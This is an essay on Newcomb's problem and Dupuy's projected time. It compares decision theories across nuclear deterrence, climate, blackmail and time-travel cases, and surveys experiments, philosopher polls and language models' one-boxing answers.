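A causal decision theorist denies that the adversary's past plans depend on her choice today, though she knows that the reputation she builds today will shape his later plans. An evidentialist takes her own readiness to retaliate as favorable evidence about what he expected, but that evidence is worthless once she learns what he has done, as when radar shows missiles. A functional decision theorist treats his plans as depending on her choice even after that, provided that he made them by modelling how her government decides. If he only counted warheads and read published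 doctrine, he resembles the predictor who reads faces, and she no longer treats his plans as depending on her choice. Dupuy's argument requires more than any of these theories, because it needs an adversary whose foresight could not have failed.

Climate change has no such adversary, since the atmosphere responds to emissions without modelling the people who emit. But some past acts rested on forecasts of present policy. A company that built a coal-fired power station thirty years ago had to guess whether later governments would tax its emissions. If it guessed by working out how those governments make decisions, a functional decision theorist could say that some of the carbon dioxide now in the air depends on whether they impose the tax. This adds little to the case for the tax, because the company probably extrapolated from the politics of its day, and preventing future emissions is a far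 better reason to impose it. An evidentialist might add that one country's decision to cut emissions is a sign that similar countries are deciding the same, but that concerns what others do at the same time, not what was done in the past.

Dupuy describes another way the past can depend on the future, one that needs no predictor. The British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a painter, whom he called Gauguin, leaving his family for Tahiti to try to paint masterpieces. Only his success or failure can show whether he was right to go. Dupuy thinks humanity is in the same position with the powers it has chosen to develop, and that later events will decide how to judge the choice. He may be right, but the fact that depends on the future here is a soft one in Plantinga's sense. What Gauguin paints affects whether he was right to leave, but not the day he sailed. A happy outcome could likewise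 change the verdict on past emissions, but it would not remove any of the carbon dioxide.

An accident that nobody foresees has no predictor by definition, so causal and functional theorists find no dependence. An evidentialist may find some, because an accident can cause a choice or share a cause with it. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, an evidentialist agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. If she is convinced that she nearly always takes the $1, taking the $100 would be evidence that a ray had struck. She therefore takes the $1 and gives up $99, although her choice has no effect on whether a ray strikes her.

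Dupuy's own account of unforeseeable disasters counts against him here. He argues that ecosystems absorb abuse until they reach a threshold and then collapse, and that warning signs appear only when it is too late. He also argues that technical systems amplify small early fluctuations until a chance turn in their history looks like fate. If he is right, nobody reacts to such disasters beforehand. In projected time a future catastrophe affects the past only through the people who anticipate it, so one that nobody anticipates has no effect on the past.

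The table shows which past facts each view would treat as depending on the present choice:

| | Who acted on a forecast of the choice | Causal | Evidential | Functional | Dupuy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The adversary | None | His plans, until she knows them | His plans, if he modelled her decision | His plans, if his foresight could not fail |
| Climate change | Some investors and governments | None | Their past plans, until she knows them | Their past plans, if they modelled the decision | Whatever people did in anticipation |
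| Unforeseen accident | Nobody | None | Whatever shares a cause with the choice | None | None that anticipation could explain |

### The termite letter

A past event can vary with a choice even when the danger does not. Soares and Fallenstein devised an example involving a blackmail letter in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. Their victim was a program that played the stock market, and the blackmailer had read its source code. Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story with a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would mean $1,000,000 of damage. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and works out how she would respond to a letter. He sends one only if there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving it, or there are termites and she will not pay. She has just received the letter, which explains this rule, and has to decide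 whether to pay.

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

An evidentialist who receives the letter pays. Given the letter, if she pays, there are no termites and she loses $1,000, and if she refuses, there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. The tickle defence does not help, because she would pay even if she knew her own beliefs and desires perfectly.

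Paying looks worse when one counts the houses that get no letter. Suppose one house in twenty has termites. A homeowner who would refuse to pay loses $50,000 on average. One who would pay loses that plus $1,000 in the nineteen cases out of twenty where her house is sound, for an average of $50,950. Her willingness to pay only means that the letter comes when her house is sound instead of when it is infested.

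The evidentialist can repeat the one-boxer's taunt, since among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. The other side can reply, as two-boxers do, that the two groups started with different houses. This reply is stronger here than in Newcomb's problem, because one-boxers end up richer on average than two-boxers, while homeowners who would pay end up poorer on average than those who would refuse.

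Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse to pay. The causal theorist reasons that whether she had termites was settled before she opened the envelope. The functional theorist reasons that the output of her decision procedure affects whether the predictor writes, but not whether she has termites. Suppose that each has termites and has refused, and a neighbour asks what would have happened if she had paid. The causal theorist answers that the letter would still have come, the termites would still be there, and she would be another $1,000 poorer, which would mean that an infallible predictor had made a mistake. The functional theorist answers that the predictor would not have written.

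What the homeowner can learn from the letter also depends on what she expects to do about it. Write t for the chance of termites before the letter and s for her credence that she will pay. After reading it, she should put the chance of termites at

t(1 − s) / [t(1 − s) + (1 − t)s]

If the prior probability of termites, t, is 5 per cent, a homeowner who receives the letter and is 99 per cent sure that she will refuse to pay should think it 84 per cent likely that she has termites. If she is 99 per cent sure that she will pay, she should put the probability at about 0.05 per cent. If she is evenly undecided, the probability stays at 5 per cent, and the letter is no evidence about termites.

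It is less clear what Dupuy would advise, but his argument for one-boxing seems to apply here too. The letter is true, and would have been true if she had acted otherwise. Suppose that she refuses to pay and has termites. If she had paid, the letter would still have been true, so there would have been no termites. She should therefore compare a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000, and pay. This conclusion is hard to avoid if counterfactual dependence is only statistical dependence, as Fourny and colleagues define it.

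But the argument assumes that the predictor would still have written, which is doubtful because his rule is to keep silent when the house is infested and the owner pays. Dupuy could say that only the predictor's act depends on her choice, and then she should refuse to pay. That is the better answer, but it limits the dependence, as Soares does, to things that somebody did because of a forecast. If the dependence belongs to time itself, as in projected time, it is hard to see why the termites should not depend on her choice too.

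The letter can also serve as a model of warnings that arrive or fail to arrive according to how people would respond. Compare it with a smoke alarm, and with a prophet who fears for his reputation, as Dupuy thinks Jonah did, and so announces only disasters that will then happen:

| | People who would act on a warning | People who would ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke alarm | Hear it when in danger, and escape | Hear it when in danger, and suffer |
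| Termite letter | Hear from him only when they are safe | Hear from him only when in danger |
| Cautious prophet | Hear nothing, and suffer | Hear him, and suffer |

A smoke alarm depends only on the danger, so every decision theory agrees that people should act on it, because acting saves them. Under the termite rule, a warning would be useless even if the $1,000 paid for fumigation, because people who pay receive the letter only when there is nothing to fumigate. The cautious prophet is worse, because he fails to warn exactly the people he could have saved. Yet a forecaster who strictly followed Dupuy's advice to look for a fixed point would behave like the cautious prophet when people could prevent the disaster. To save lives, a forecaster has to be willing to give warnings that turn out to be wrong because people act on them.

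### A report from after the war

Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, discuss a stranger case devised by the philosopher Nikk Effingham. His future self appears, dying of radiation sickness, and reports that a nuclear war will kill everyone. Nobody can change what happens, so war looks likely. But he would give the same report if somebody used torture or hypnosis to make the present Effingham believe that a war had taken place, poisoned him with polonium and sent him back in time. Everyone else would then live. Effingham thinks it is rational to do this.

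An evidentialist has a reason to stage the hoax. The report is strong evidence of a war unless somebody stages the hoax, which would explain the report and return the chance of war to what it was before the report. Effingham holds that a causal theorist should agree, because in stories of time travel the hoax *brings about* the peace.

Effingham starts with a man in good health who plans to travel to 1930 and kill his own grandfather. A bookmaker offers odds of ten million to one on the man's success. Nobody should take the bet, since success is impossible. We should rely on the counterfactual "if he tried, he would fail", even if he could fail only by a remarkable fluke. Effingham concludes that a possible world containing a very improbable event is always closer than one containing an impossible event. An improbable event can therefore depend on a choice if the alternative is impossible.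 In another of his cases, tricking an enemy into trying a time machine causes a virus to kill the enemy first, because only the virus could stop him.

Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that this shows at best that impossibility matters. They give a companion case in which tomorrow's newspaper, brought back from the future, reports that a person with one thumb will find a coveted statue. Effingham would cut off a thumb. Yet the newspaper's reader could cut off a thumb and some other one-thumbed person could still find the statue. Holding fixed that everyone else has two thumbs would exclude this, but together with the newspaper report it amounts to holding fixed that the reader will find the statue and will have one thumb when she does. She then has no need to cut off a thumb, because she can already expect to lose one somehow and to find the statue.

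They think that the same objection applies to the war, and it does. A hoax does not exclude a war. The victim could be on his way back to the past on Monday, believing a falsehood, and the missiles could fly on Tuesday. Suppose that war comes in 100 of every 1,000 such histories, for reasons that a hoax would not affect. If people are ready to stage the hoax, war still comes in 100 of them. In some of the other 900, they also hear a report of war, and they torture and poison a man to account for it. Like the homeowner who pays, they have made sure that the bad news is sometimes false without reducing the danger.

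It would be more rational to work against the war than to attempt the hoax. If the report is true, both will fail. If it might be mistaken, efforts to prevent a war at least address its causes. The carpenter in Dupuy's parable of Noah likewise responds to a staged report of disaster by helping to build the ark. But projected time requires treating the foretold disaster as fixed while deliberating. Someone who did so would have to look for another way out, and the only one in Effingham's story is to change where the report came from.

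Good news from the future is not much easier to act on. Bourne and Caddick Bourne quote a 1982 letter in which David Lewis imagines someone about to go into battle. Armour would greatly improve his chances of surviving but would cost him everything he has. He learns from a trustworthy source in the future that he will survive, but not whether he bought the armour. Lewis, a committed two-boxer, wrote that he had "no idea" whether buying it would be rational. A government with equally good evidence that there would be no nuclear war this century would face the same question about paying for safer command systems.

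### When a public prediction can be correct

Newcomb's predictor keeps his forecast secret, and *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) shows why this secrecy matters. It is easy to build a box that flashes a green light when it is fed the prediction that it will flash red, and a red light when it is fed the prediction that it will flash green. Such a box can be fully deterministic. In 1814 the French mathematician Laplace described an intelligence that could foresee everything because it knew the laws of nature and the state of every particle. Even this intelligence could not correctly tell the box which light would flash, although it could write down the right answer and hide it.

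The announced prediction is one of the causes of the flash. To predict the flash correctly, the predictor must therefore first know what it will predict, but as soon as it knows that, it has to change its prediction. More information and faster calculation do not help.

If the intelligence could never be wrong, something would have to go wrong with the box every time, such as a loose wire, just as something must always stop the time traveller from killing his grandfather. Ismael avoids these coincidences by denying that anyone inside the universe could have the intelligence's knowledge. However many past events a predictor knows about, they settle the future only if nothing else could interfere, and he can never establish that. In special relativity, influences can always reach a future event from regions too far away to have affected him by the time he made his prediction.

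Dupuy's appeal to an accident faces a problem whether or not the forecaster can be wrong. If an infallible forecaster announced a flood to a town that was able and determined to stop it, the town's efforts would have to fail through some mishap. The accident would then be certain, so its probability could not be a small ε. If the forecaster can be wrong, the town builds a flood wall and the forecast turns out false, so the loop needs no accident.

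A prediction can affect the event it predicts. Ismael notes that this effect is negligible for cosmology or the tides in New Zealand, but very disruptive in social life, where anyone inclined to be disagreeable can act against a prediction once he has heard it. Predicting an asteroid's path also has a negligible effect on it until somebody can deflect the asteroid. A prediction can also help make itself true. If someone asks an oracle whether its next answer will be "yes", it can safely answer "yes", and Ismael regards a decision as a self-fulfilling prediction of much the same kind.

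A forecaster can also make a correct public prediction by leaving out the information people could use to escape it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) takes its title from an old story in which a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo, where Death had expected to find him. If Death had announced the city as well as the day, the man could have gone to the other one. Yudkowsky and Soares value the man's survival at $1,000,000 and set the cost of the journey at $1,000. A functional decision theorist stays in Damascus, because Death will be wherever she is and staying saves her $1,000. A causal theorist treats Death's whereabouts as independent of his choice, so whichever city he expects to be in, he has reason to choose the other. Yudkowsky and Soares add that he would not pay a dollar to decide by a truly random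 coin, though it would give him an even chance of escaping.

Wolpert and Benford's two games help distinguish hidden forecasts from public ones. In the one-boxer's game, the agent cannot change the predictor's accuracy, and in the two-boxer's game, she cannot change the forecast. Wolpert and Benford point out that neither game depends on the order of events. If the "prediction" comes after the choice, the one-boxer fears that the predictor can see what she took, while the two-boxer is confident that she can hide it from him. They also argue that the predictor's exact accuracy does not matter, because the two games conflict at almost any level of accuracy.

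Neither game covers a public forecast. An agent who has heard the forecast can make her choice depend on it, for instance by always doing the opposite, and then the predictor cannot also control how accurate he is. Ismael's box responds to forecasts in this way, and so does a town that builds a wall when it hears that a flood is predicted. A public prediction of a catastrophe can be correct if people cannot or will not prevent the catastrophe, or if their reaction helps to cause it. It can also be correct if it omits what they would need to know to prevent the catastrophe, or if it gives a probability that already allows for their reaction, as the consistent forecast calculated earlier did.

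### What would settle the dispute in a given case

Newcomb's story may leave open which game the agent is playing, but for a real catastrophe people can look for the facts that would settle it. They need to find a forecaster or an adversary whose action before the present choice affects how that choice will turn out. That action must also have tracked the choice itself, not just a trait or public statement that usually goes with it.

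Historians with access to an adversary's old files could test whether he predicted decisions in nuclear crises. They would look at past crises in which governments had similar weapons and made similar declarations, but some later gave in and others held firm. If the adversary had told the two groups apart in advance, he was foreseeing their decisions, and a leader today would have some reason to think that a similar adversary has already taken hers into account. If his assessments were no better than a guess from weapons and declarations, she should treat her own adversary's plans as given and consider only what her decision will cause.

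For climate change, the predictors would be investors, and their files would show whether they had assumed different carbon taxes for countries that later imposed them than for similar countries that did not. Even if investors had predicted policy perfectly, only some past investments would depend on present policy. If nobody foresaw an accident, there are no such files, and the only way to make it less likely is to remove its causes.

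## Whether one-boxing is a second rationality or wishful thinking

Critics say that one-boxers mistake a sign of a good outcome for a means to it. The decision theorist James Joyce, quoted in *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019), writes that the one-boxer "made an irrational choice that cost her $1,000". Dupuy answers that there are two ways of being rational. He prepared this answer in *Temps et rationalité* by studying people whom almost everyone calls irrational. They copy others when they are unsure, change their beliefs to escape an inner conflict, keep spending on a losing venture because of what they have already spent, or act against their own better judgement. Dupuy found that in all these cases the agent gives herself a power over the past and observes herself as if from outside. He found both features in the evidentialist's choice too, but still defended the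 evidentialist as rational.

The sunk cost fallacy illustrates the power over the past. Suppose a man has paid $80 for a concert ticket and has a fever on the night. He would rather stay in bed, but he goes so that he will not have wasted the money. He is right that whether he wasted the $80 depends on what he does tonight, but this is a soft fact about the past, in Plantinga's sense. The hard fact that he is $80 poorer stays the same whatever he does, so he gives up a comfortable evening only so that his past spending can be described more favorably.

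Weakness of will illustrates the view from outside. A woman who stopped smoking a month ago lights one cigarette. As a stranger might, she takes this as evidence that she never had the strength to stop, and she smokes the rest of the packet. A stranger could reasonably predict that she would, but she could still put the packet away.

One-boxing's resemblance to these cases seems to support the critics, but it does not settle the question, because the one-boxer wants money and nearly always gets it, while the man with the fever gets only the thought that he was not wasteful. Dupuy had a further reason to need the evidentialist's choice to be defensible. The same essay treats the backward induction paradox as a Newcomb problem and concludes that two people can rationally make an exchange, such as Peter and Mary's over the loaf, relying on a promise nobody can enforce.

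### Weber's Calvinists

Dupuy's most ambitious example comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who in 1905 connected the rise of capitalism with the doctrine of predestination. Calvinists believed that God had chosen, before the world began, who would be saved, and that nothing anyone did could alter the choice. One might expect such people to take life easily. Weber argued that they worked without rest, because they came to regard diligence and success in one's calling as a sign of having been chosen. The believer's position looks like this:

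| | God chose her | God did not choose her |
|---|---|---|
| She works hard | Salvation after a hard life | Damnation after a hard life |
| She takes it easy | Salvation after an easy life | Damnation after an easy life |

For a believer in predestination, taking it easy is better than working whether or not God has chosen her, just as taking both boxes is better whatever the predictor has put in them. She works anyway, to show that God chose her long ago.

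Dupuy groups this with the smoking gene as a Newcomb problem with a common cause. God's grace makes people diligent and saves them, just as Fisher's gene would make people smoke and make them ill. That grouping makes the example awkward for projected time, because Dupuy's argument about the boxes needs an agent who is free to choose either way and a predictor who would have been right in both cases. If grace never fails to make the chosen work hard, it is hard to see how a chosen believer is free to be idle. If grace sometimes fails, an idle believer might have been chosen anyway, and she could have been idle without losing her salvation.

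The example would fit the later argument much better if God chose people *because* he foresaw how they would live. He would then be an essential predictor who also hands out the prize. But the Calvinists rejected a similar doctrine, taught by followers of the Dutch theologian Arminius, that God elects those whose faith he foresees. For a strict Calvinist, God's choice explains the believer's conduct and does not respond to it.

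Working hard also loses its value as a sign once people do it for reassurance, just as quitting smoking does when people quit only to make it less likely that they carry Fisher's gene. So if Weber was right about the Calvinists, which historians dispute, they support Dupuy's claim that people act for the sake of a past they cannot cause, but not his claim that such people reason as the one-boxer does when facing an essential predictor. If Dupuy approves of the Calvinists' reasoning, he should also advise carriers of Fisher's gene to give up smoking, even though smoking is harmless on Fisher's hypothesis.

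### Experiments on signs and hidden forecasts

In 1984 the psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky tested a secular version of the Calvinist's motive. Students held an arm in painfully cold water for as long as they could, then exercised and did it again. Before the second trial, they were told that tolerance of cold after exercise showed which of two types of heart a person had, and that people with one type lived longer. Some were told that the healthier type meant more tolerance, and others that it meant less. Many changed their time in the water in the direction that indicated a longer life, though this could not affect which type of heart they had. Most denied having changed it on purpose.

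The denials matter because a student who admits that she kept her arm in the water to get good news has little reason to believe the news. The sign reassures only people who hide their motive from themselves. But a one-boxer can openly say that she is leaving the $1,000 to get the million, and she still finds the money if the predictor is as reliable as described.

Tversky returned to the subject with Eldar Shafir in 1992. They had students play prisoner's dilemmas and found that more cooperated when they did not know the other player's move than when they knew it, whichever move it was. Most of their participants also took one box in a version of Newcomb's problem with a computer as predictor. Shafir and Tversky described this as "quasi-magical" thinking, in which people act as if they could influence something they would agree, if asked, is beyond their influence.

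This result fits evidentialism better than the theory that Fourny and Reiche developed with Dupuy. If Mary is an evidentialist, she stops cooperating once she knows what Peter did, whereas in the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium she still pays for the loaf. If ordinary people reasoned as that theory describes, telling them that the other player had cooperated should not have made them less cooperative.

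The largest recent experiment uses artificial intelligence as the predictor. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*, ran four preregistered online studies with 1,305 people. In the basic task, Box A held $1 and Box B held $3 or nothing. One group read that an AI system had predicted their choice and had left Box B empty if it expected them to take both. A control group read that a random device had filled it. Nobody learned how reliable the AI was. A third study replaced the boxes with stories about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and a freelance job. The shares who took one box, or its equivalent in the stories, were:

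| | Prediction by AI | Control without prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (200 people) | 41% | 26% |
| Study 2 (601 people), no contact with the system beforehand | 45% | 15.3% |
| Study 2, after a chat with the AI or a random draw | 42% | 15.3% |
| Study 3 (303 people), three stories | 26.7% | 10.6% |

In the stories, a human expert's prediction had a somewhat larger effect than an AI's, with 36.6 per cent choosing the equivalent of one box. Across the first two studies, the AI's prediction multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39.

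In the control groups, a random device filled the box. No decision theory justifies leaving a dollar behind in that case, yet between 15 and 26 per cent of participants did so. Some presumably misunderstood the task or did not care about a dollar, and there is no reason to think the AI groups lacked such people. A belief in prediction might therefore explain 15 percentage points of the one-boxing in the first study and about 30 in the second.

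These people were probably not calculating expected values either. With prizes of $3 and $1, one-boxing has the higher conditional expectation only if the predictor is right more than two-thirds of the time. Participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62 per cent on average, which makes one box worth $1.86 and both boxes worth $2.14. One-boxers did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than two-boxers did. Naito and Shirado conclude that belief in the predictor is not enough to explain one-boxing, and that one-boxers also feel that what they do must match what they were going to do. They call this combination "predictive binding" and decline to call it irrational.

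The AI predicted nothing. The contents of the box did not depend on anyone's choice, so each one-boxer lost a dollar. Naito and Shirado put the cost at between 10.7 and 42.9 per cent of earnings, depending on the AI's supposed forecast. The percentage varies because a dollar is a larger share of the $1 a two-boxer gets when the box is empty than of the $4 they get when it is full.

In a fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the forecast after each. For half of them the AI always forecast two boxes, so Box B was always empty. One-boxing fell, which raised the share of correct forecasts from 48.5 to 69.3 per cent even though the forecast never changed. About 31 per cent still took one box in the last round. For the other half the AI always forecast one box, and one-boxing held steady. People in that group who kept taking one box saw a correct forecast every time and could not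 tell that the $3 would have been there if they had taken both.

These findings partly support Dupuy's claim that people already live in projected time. Many people treat an earlier forecast as if it matched whatever they choose, even without a record of successful predictions to persuade them. But nobody asked the one-boxers what the box would have contained had they taken both, so the results don't show whether they reasoned as Dupuy does or as evidentialists do. The forecast was also hidden until after the choice, whereas projected time involves forecasts that people hear and then fulfil. One exploratory result fits Dupuy's diagnosis poorly. He attributes people's inaction before catastrophes to an idea about freedom and the future, but beliefs about free will and determinism were not associated with the choice of boxes, while greater willingness to take risks and greater knowledge of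 AI were.

### What philosophers answer

Philosophers, who have usually met the arguments, lean the other way. In the 2020 PhilPapers online survey of professional philosophers, 39 per cent of those who answered the question favoured taking both boxes and 31 per cent favoured taking one. In 2009, 31 per cent favoured both boxes, 21 per cent favoured one and 47 per cent gave some other answer. The essay *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* sets the two surveys side by side, but only the 2009 figures include people who skipped the question or did not know the problem, counting them among the other answers. Among philosophers who took a side, about 40 per cent were one-boxers in 2009 and 44 per cent in 2020. The later survey also reached a wider group of departments, so the change need not mean that anyone was persuaded.

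According to the same essay, a comparison of many polls of the general public found a more even split, close to half and half in the larger ones, with one-boxing slightly ahead. These polls used imaginary stakes of a million and a thousand. Naito and Shirado's participants played for real money, $3 against $1, and fewer than half took one box.

A majority for either answer would prove little, since Joyce and Dupuy could both accept these percentages and still disagree. The two-boxers' lead among philosophers could mean that training helps people see the force of the dominance argument, or that decision theory courses teach causal decision theory as the standard view.

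### What language models answer

Researchers have put the same question to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, now called DTBench. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* summarises their finding that models that reasoned better about decision theory, and more capable models generally, were more likely to take one box. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, DTBench has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether to take one box, which have none. By August 2026 the best models answered almost all of the first kind correctly. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98 per cent of them right.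 A model's ability to identify what each theory recommends is therefore separate from its preference among the theories.

That preference has mostly been for one box. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, an informal test from June 2025, got that answer from OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o and from Claude Sonnet 4, among others. In early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* repeated the test by hand with seven newer models, and all seven chose one box. (A "thirder" takes one side in an unrelated puzzle about probability.) Six also chose to smoke in the case of the gene, a combination that functional decision theory recommends. The seventh, Qwen3-Max, declined to give a personal answer about smoking.

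A follow-up question casts doubt on whether the models applied any theory consistently. The writer cut the hidden prize from $1,000,000 to $1,001. With a predictor who is right 99 times in 100, one box is worth about $991 and both boxes about $1,010, so evidential and functional decision theory both recommend taking both. Only DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to both boxes. Grok 4 did the same calculation as DeepSeek but still took one box. Claude Opus 4.5 also took one box, comparing $1,001 with $1,000. That comparison is right only if the predictor cannot be wrong, as with Dupuy's essential predictor, but the models gave no sign of having chosen that interpretation for a reason.

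The models may only be reproducing their training data. A reader of *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one boxing*, the version of the 2025 test posted on the forum LessWrong, noticed that some answers used the name "Omega" for the predictor. Philosophers seldom use that name, but it is the usual one on LessWrong, where most users favour one box. The philosopher David Freeborn gave several models the questions of the 2020 PhilPapers survey and found that their answers often agreed where philosophers do not. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, he suspects that the agreement comes from training data and the instructions that companies give their models, and he hesitates to call the answers beliefs. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, found a similar flattening when models imitated particular philosophers.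 Agreement among seven models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among seven people who had thought the problem through separately.

Training can also change a model's preference. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (2026) describes training Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy scores 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 2 and the other loses 1. The trainers sampled 16 attempts at each problem and scored each attempt by its average result against the other 15. If eight attempts cooperate and eight defect, each cooperator averages about −0.07 and each defector about 1.07. The training therefore strengthens defection, although all 16 would score higher if they all cooperated than if they all defected. Afterwards the model was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory.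 On the attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and two moved the other way.

That training gave Kimi no new argument about the boxes. It changed which answer the model preferred by rewarding behaviour in a different game, and a person's schooling or profession might shape their preference in the same way. The scores also need careful interpretation because, as a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of one of Anthropic's models, points out, some attitude questions count an answer as causal even though someone who rejects causal decision theory could easily give it. One such question is whether an assistant must warn a programmer that her program will learn to behave as that theory prescribes.

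### Whether there are two ways of being rational

The surveys and experiments cannot show that one-boxing is correct, so the charge of wishful thinking has to be answered by argument. Viger and colleagues try to answer it by arguing that a decision is not an isolated event, and they compare it to a golf swing. A golfer who plans to stop as soon as she has hit the ball, perhaps because her shoulder is sore, hits it badly. The follow-through comes after the ball has left, but it is not independent of how the swing begins. Similarly, they argue, a rational person's choice has to cohere with the beliefs and dispositions that the predictor detected. They add that the usual argument for taking both boxes would apply just as well to someone whom no predictor had examined.

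The comparison explains why a person who plans to defect at the last moment will probably not find the million. It is less helpful to someone already standing in front of the boxes. If she has always been inclined to take both, coherence requires her to take both, and she gets $1,000. Similarly, the golfer would lose nothing if a friend unexpectedly caught her club just after the ball had gone. Viger and colleagues give a good reason to become a one-boxer before meeting the predictor, but causal decision theorists already accept that reason.

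*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) argues that no second rationality is needed. It holds that predictions good enough for evidential decision theory to recommend one box are possible without anything fantastic, and that in such cases taking both boxes is right. Nearly perfect predictions would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts accurately, and then, it argues, causal decision theory itself recommends one box. The usual reasoning behind that claim is that a simulated chooser cannot tell that she is simulated. Let s be her credence that she is the simulation, and suppose she wants the real participant to be rich. Taking one box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000 if she is simulated, and costs her $1,000 if she is real. One box is therefore better when s × 1,000,000 is greater than (1 − s) × 1,000, or when s is above 1/1,001. On this account, the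 one-boxer facing a simulator is choosing a means to the $1,000,000 after all, while the two-boxer's reasoning is right for voters and players in a prisoner's dilemma, whom the paper also discusses.

The economist David Kreps is more tolerant and holds that no single model of choice deserves the name "rational". This is sound advice for social scientists. Fourny and colleagues say that people may have different forms of rationality, and they propose their equilibrium to explain exchanges and promises that the Nash equilibrium does not predict. That explanation has to be tested against how people behave, and players cooperate less once they know each other's moves, which counts against it.

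Someone facing the boxes wants to know what she should do, not only how various people choose. If she knows that the predictor could not have been wrong, or that he predicted nothing, as in Naito and Shirado's studies, we should not call both choices rational. Kreps's tolerance is most plausible when the predictor reads faces or character. In that case the evidentialist and the causalist can agree on everything about him, including what he would have forecast had she chosen otherwise, and still disagree about whether his record gives her a reason to leave the $1,000.
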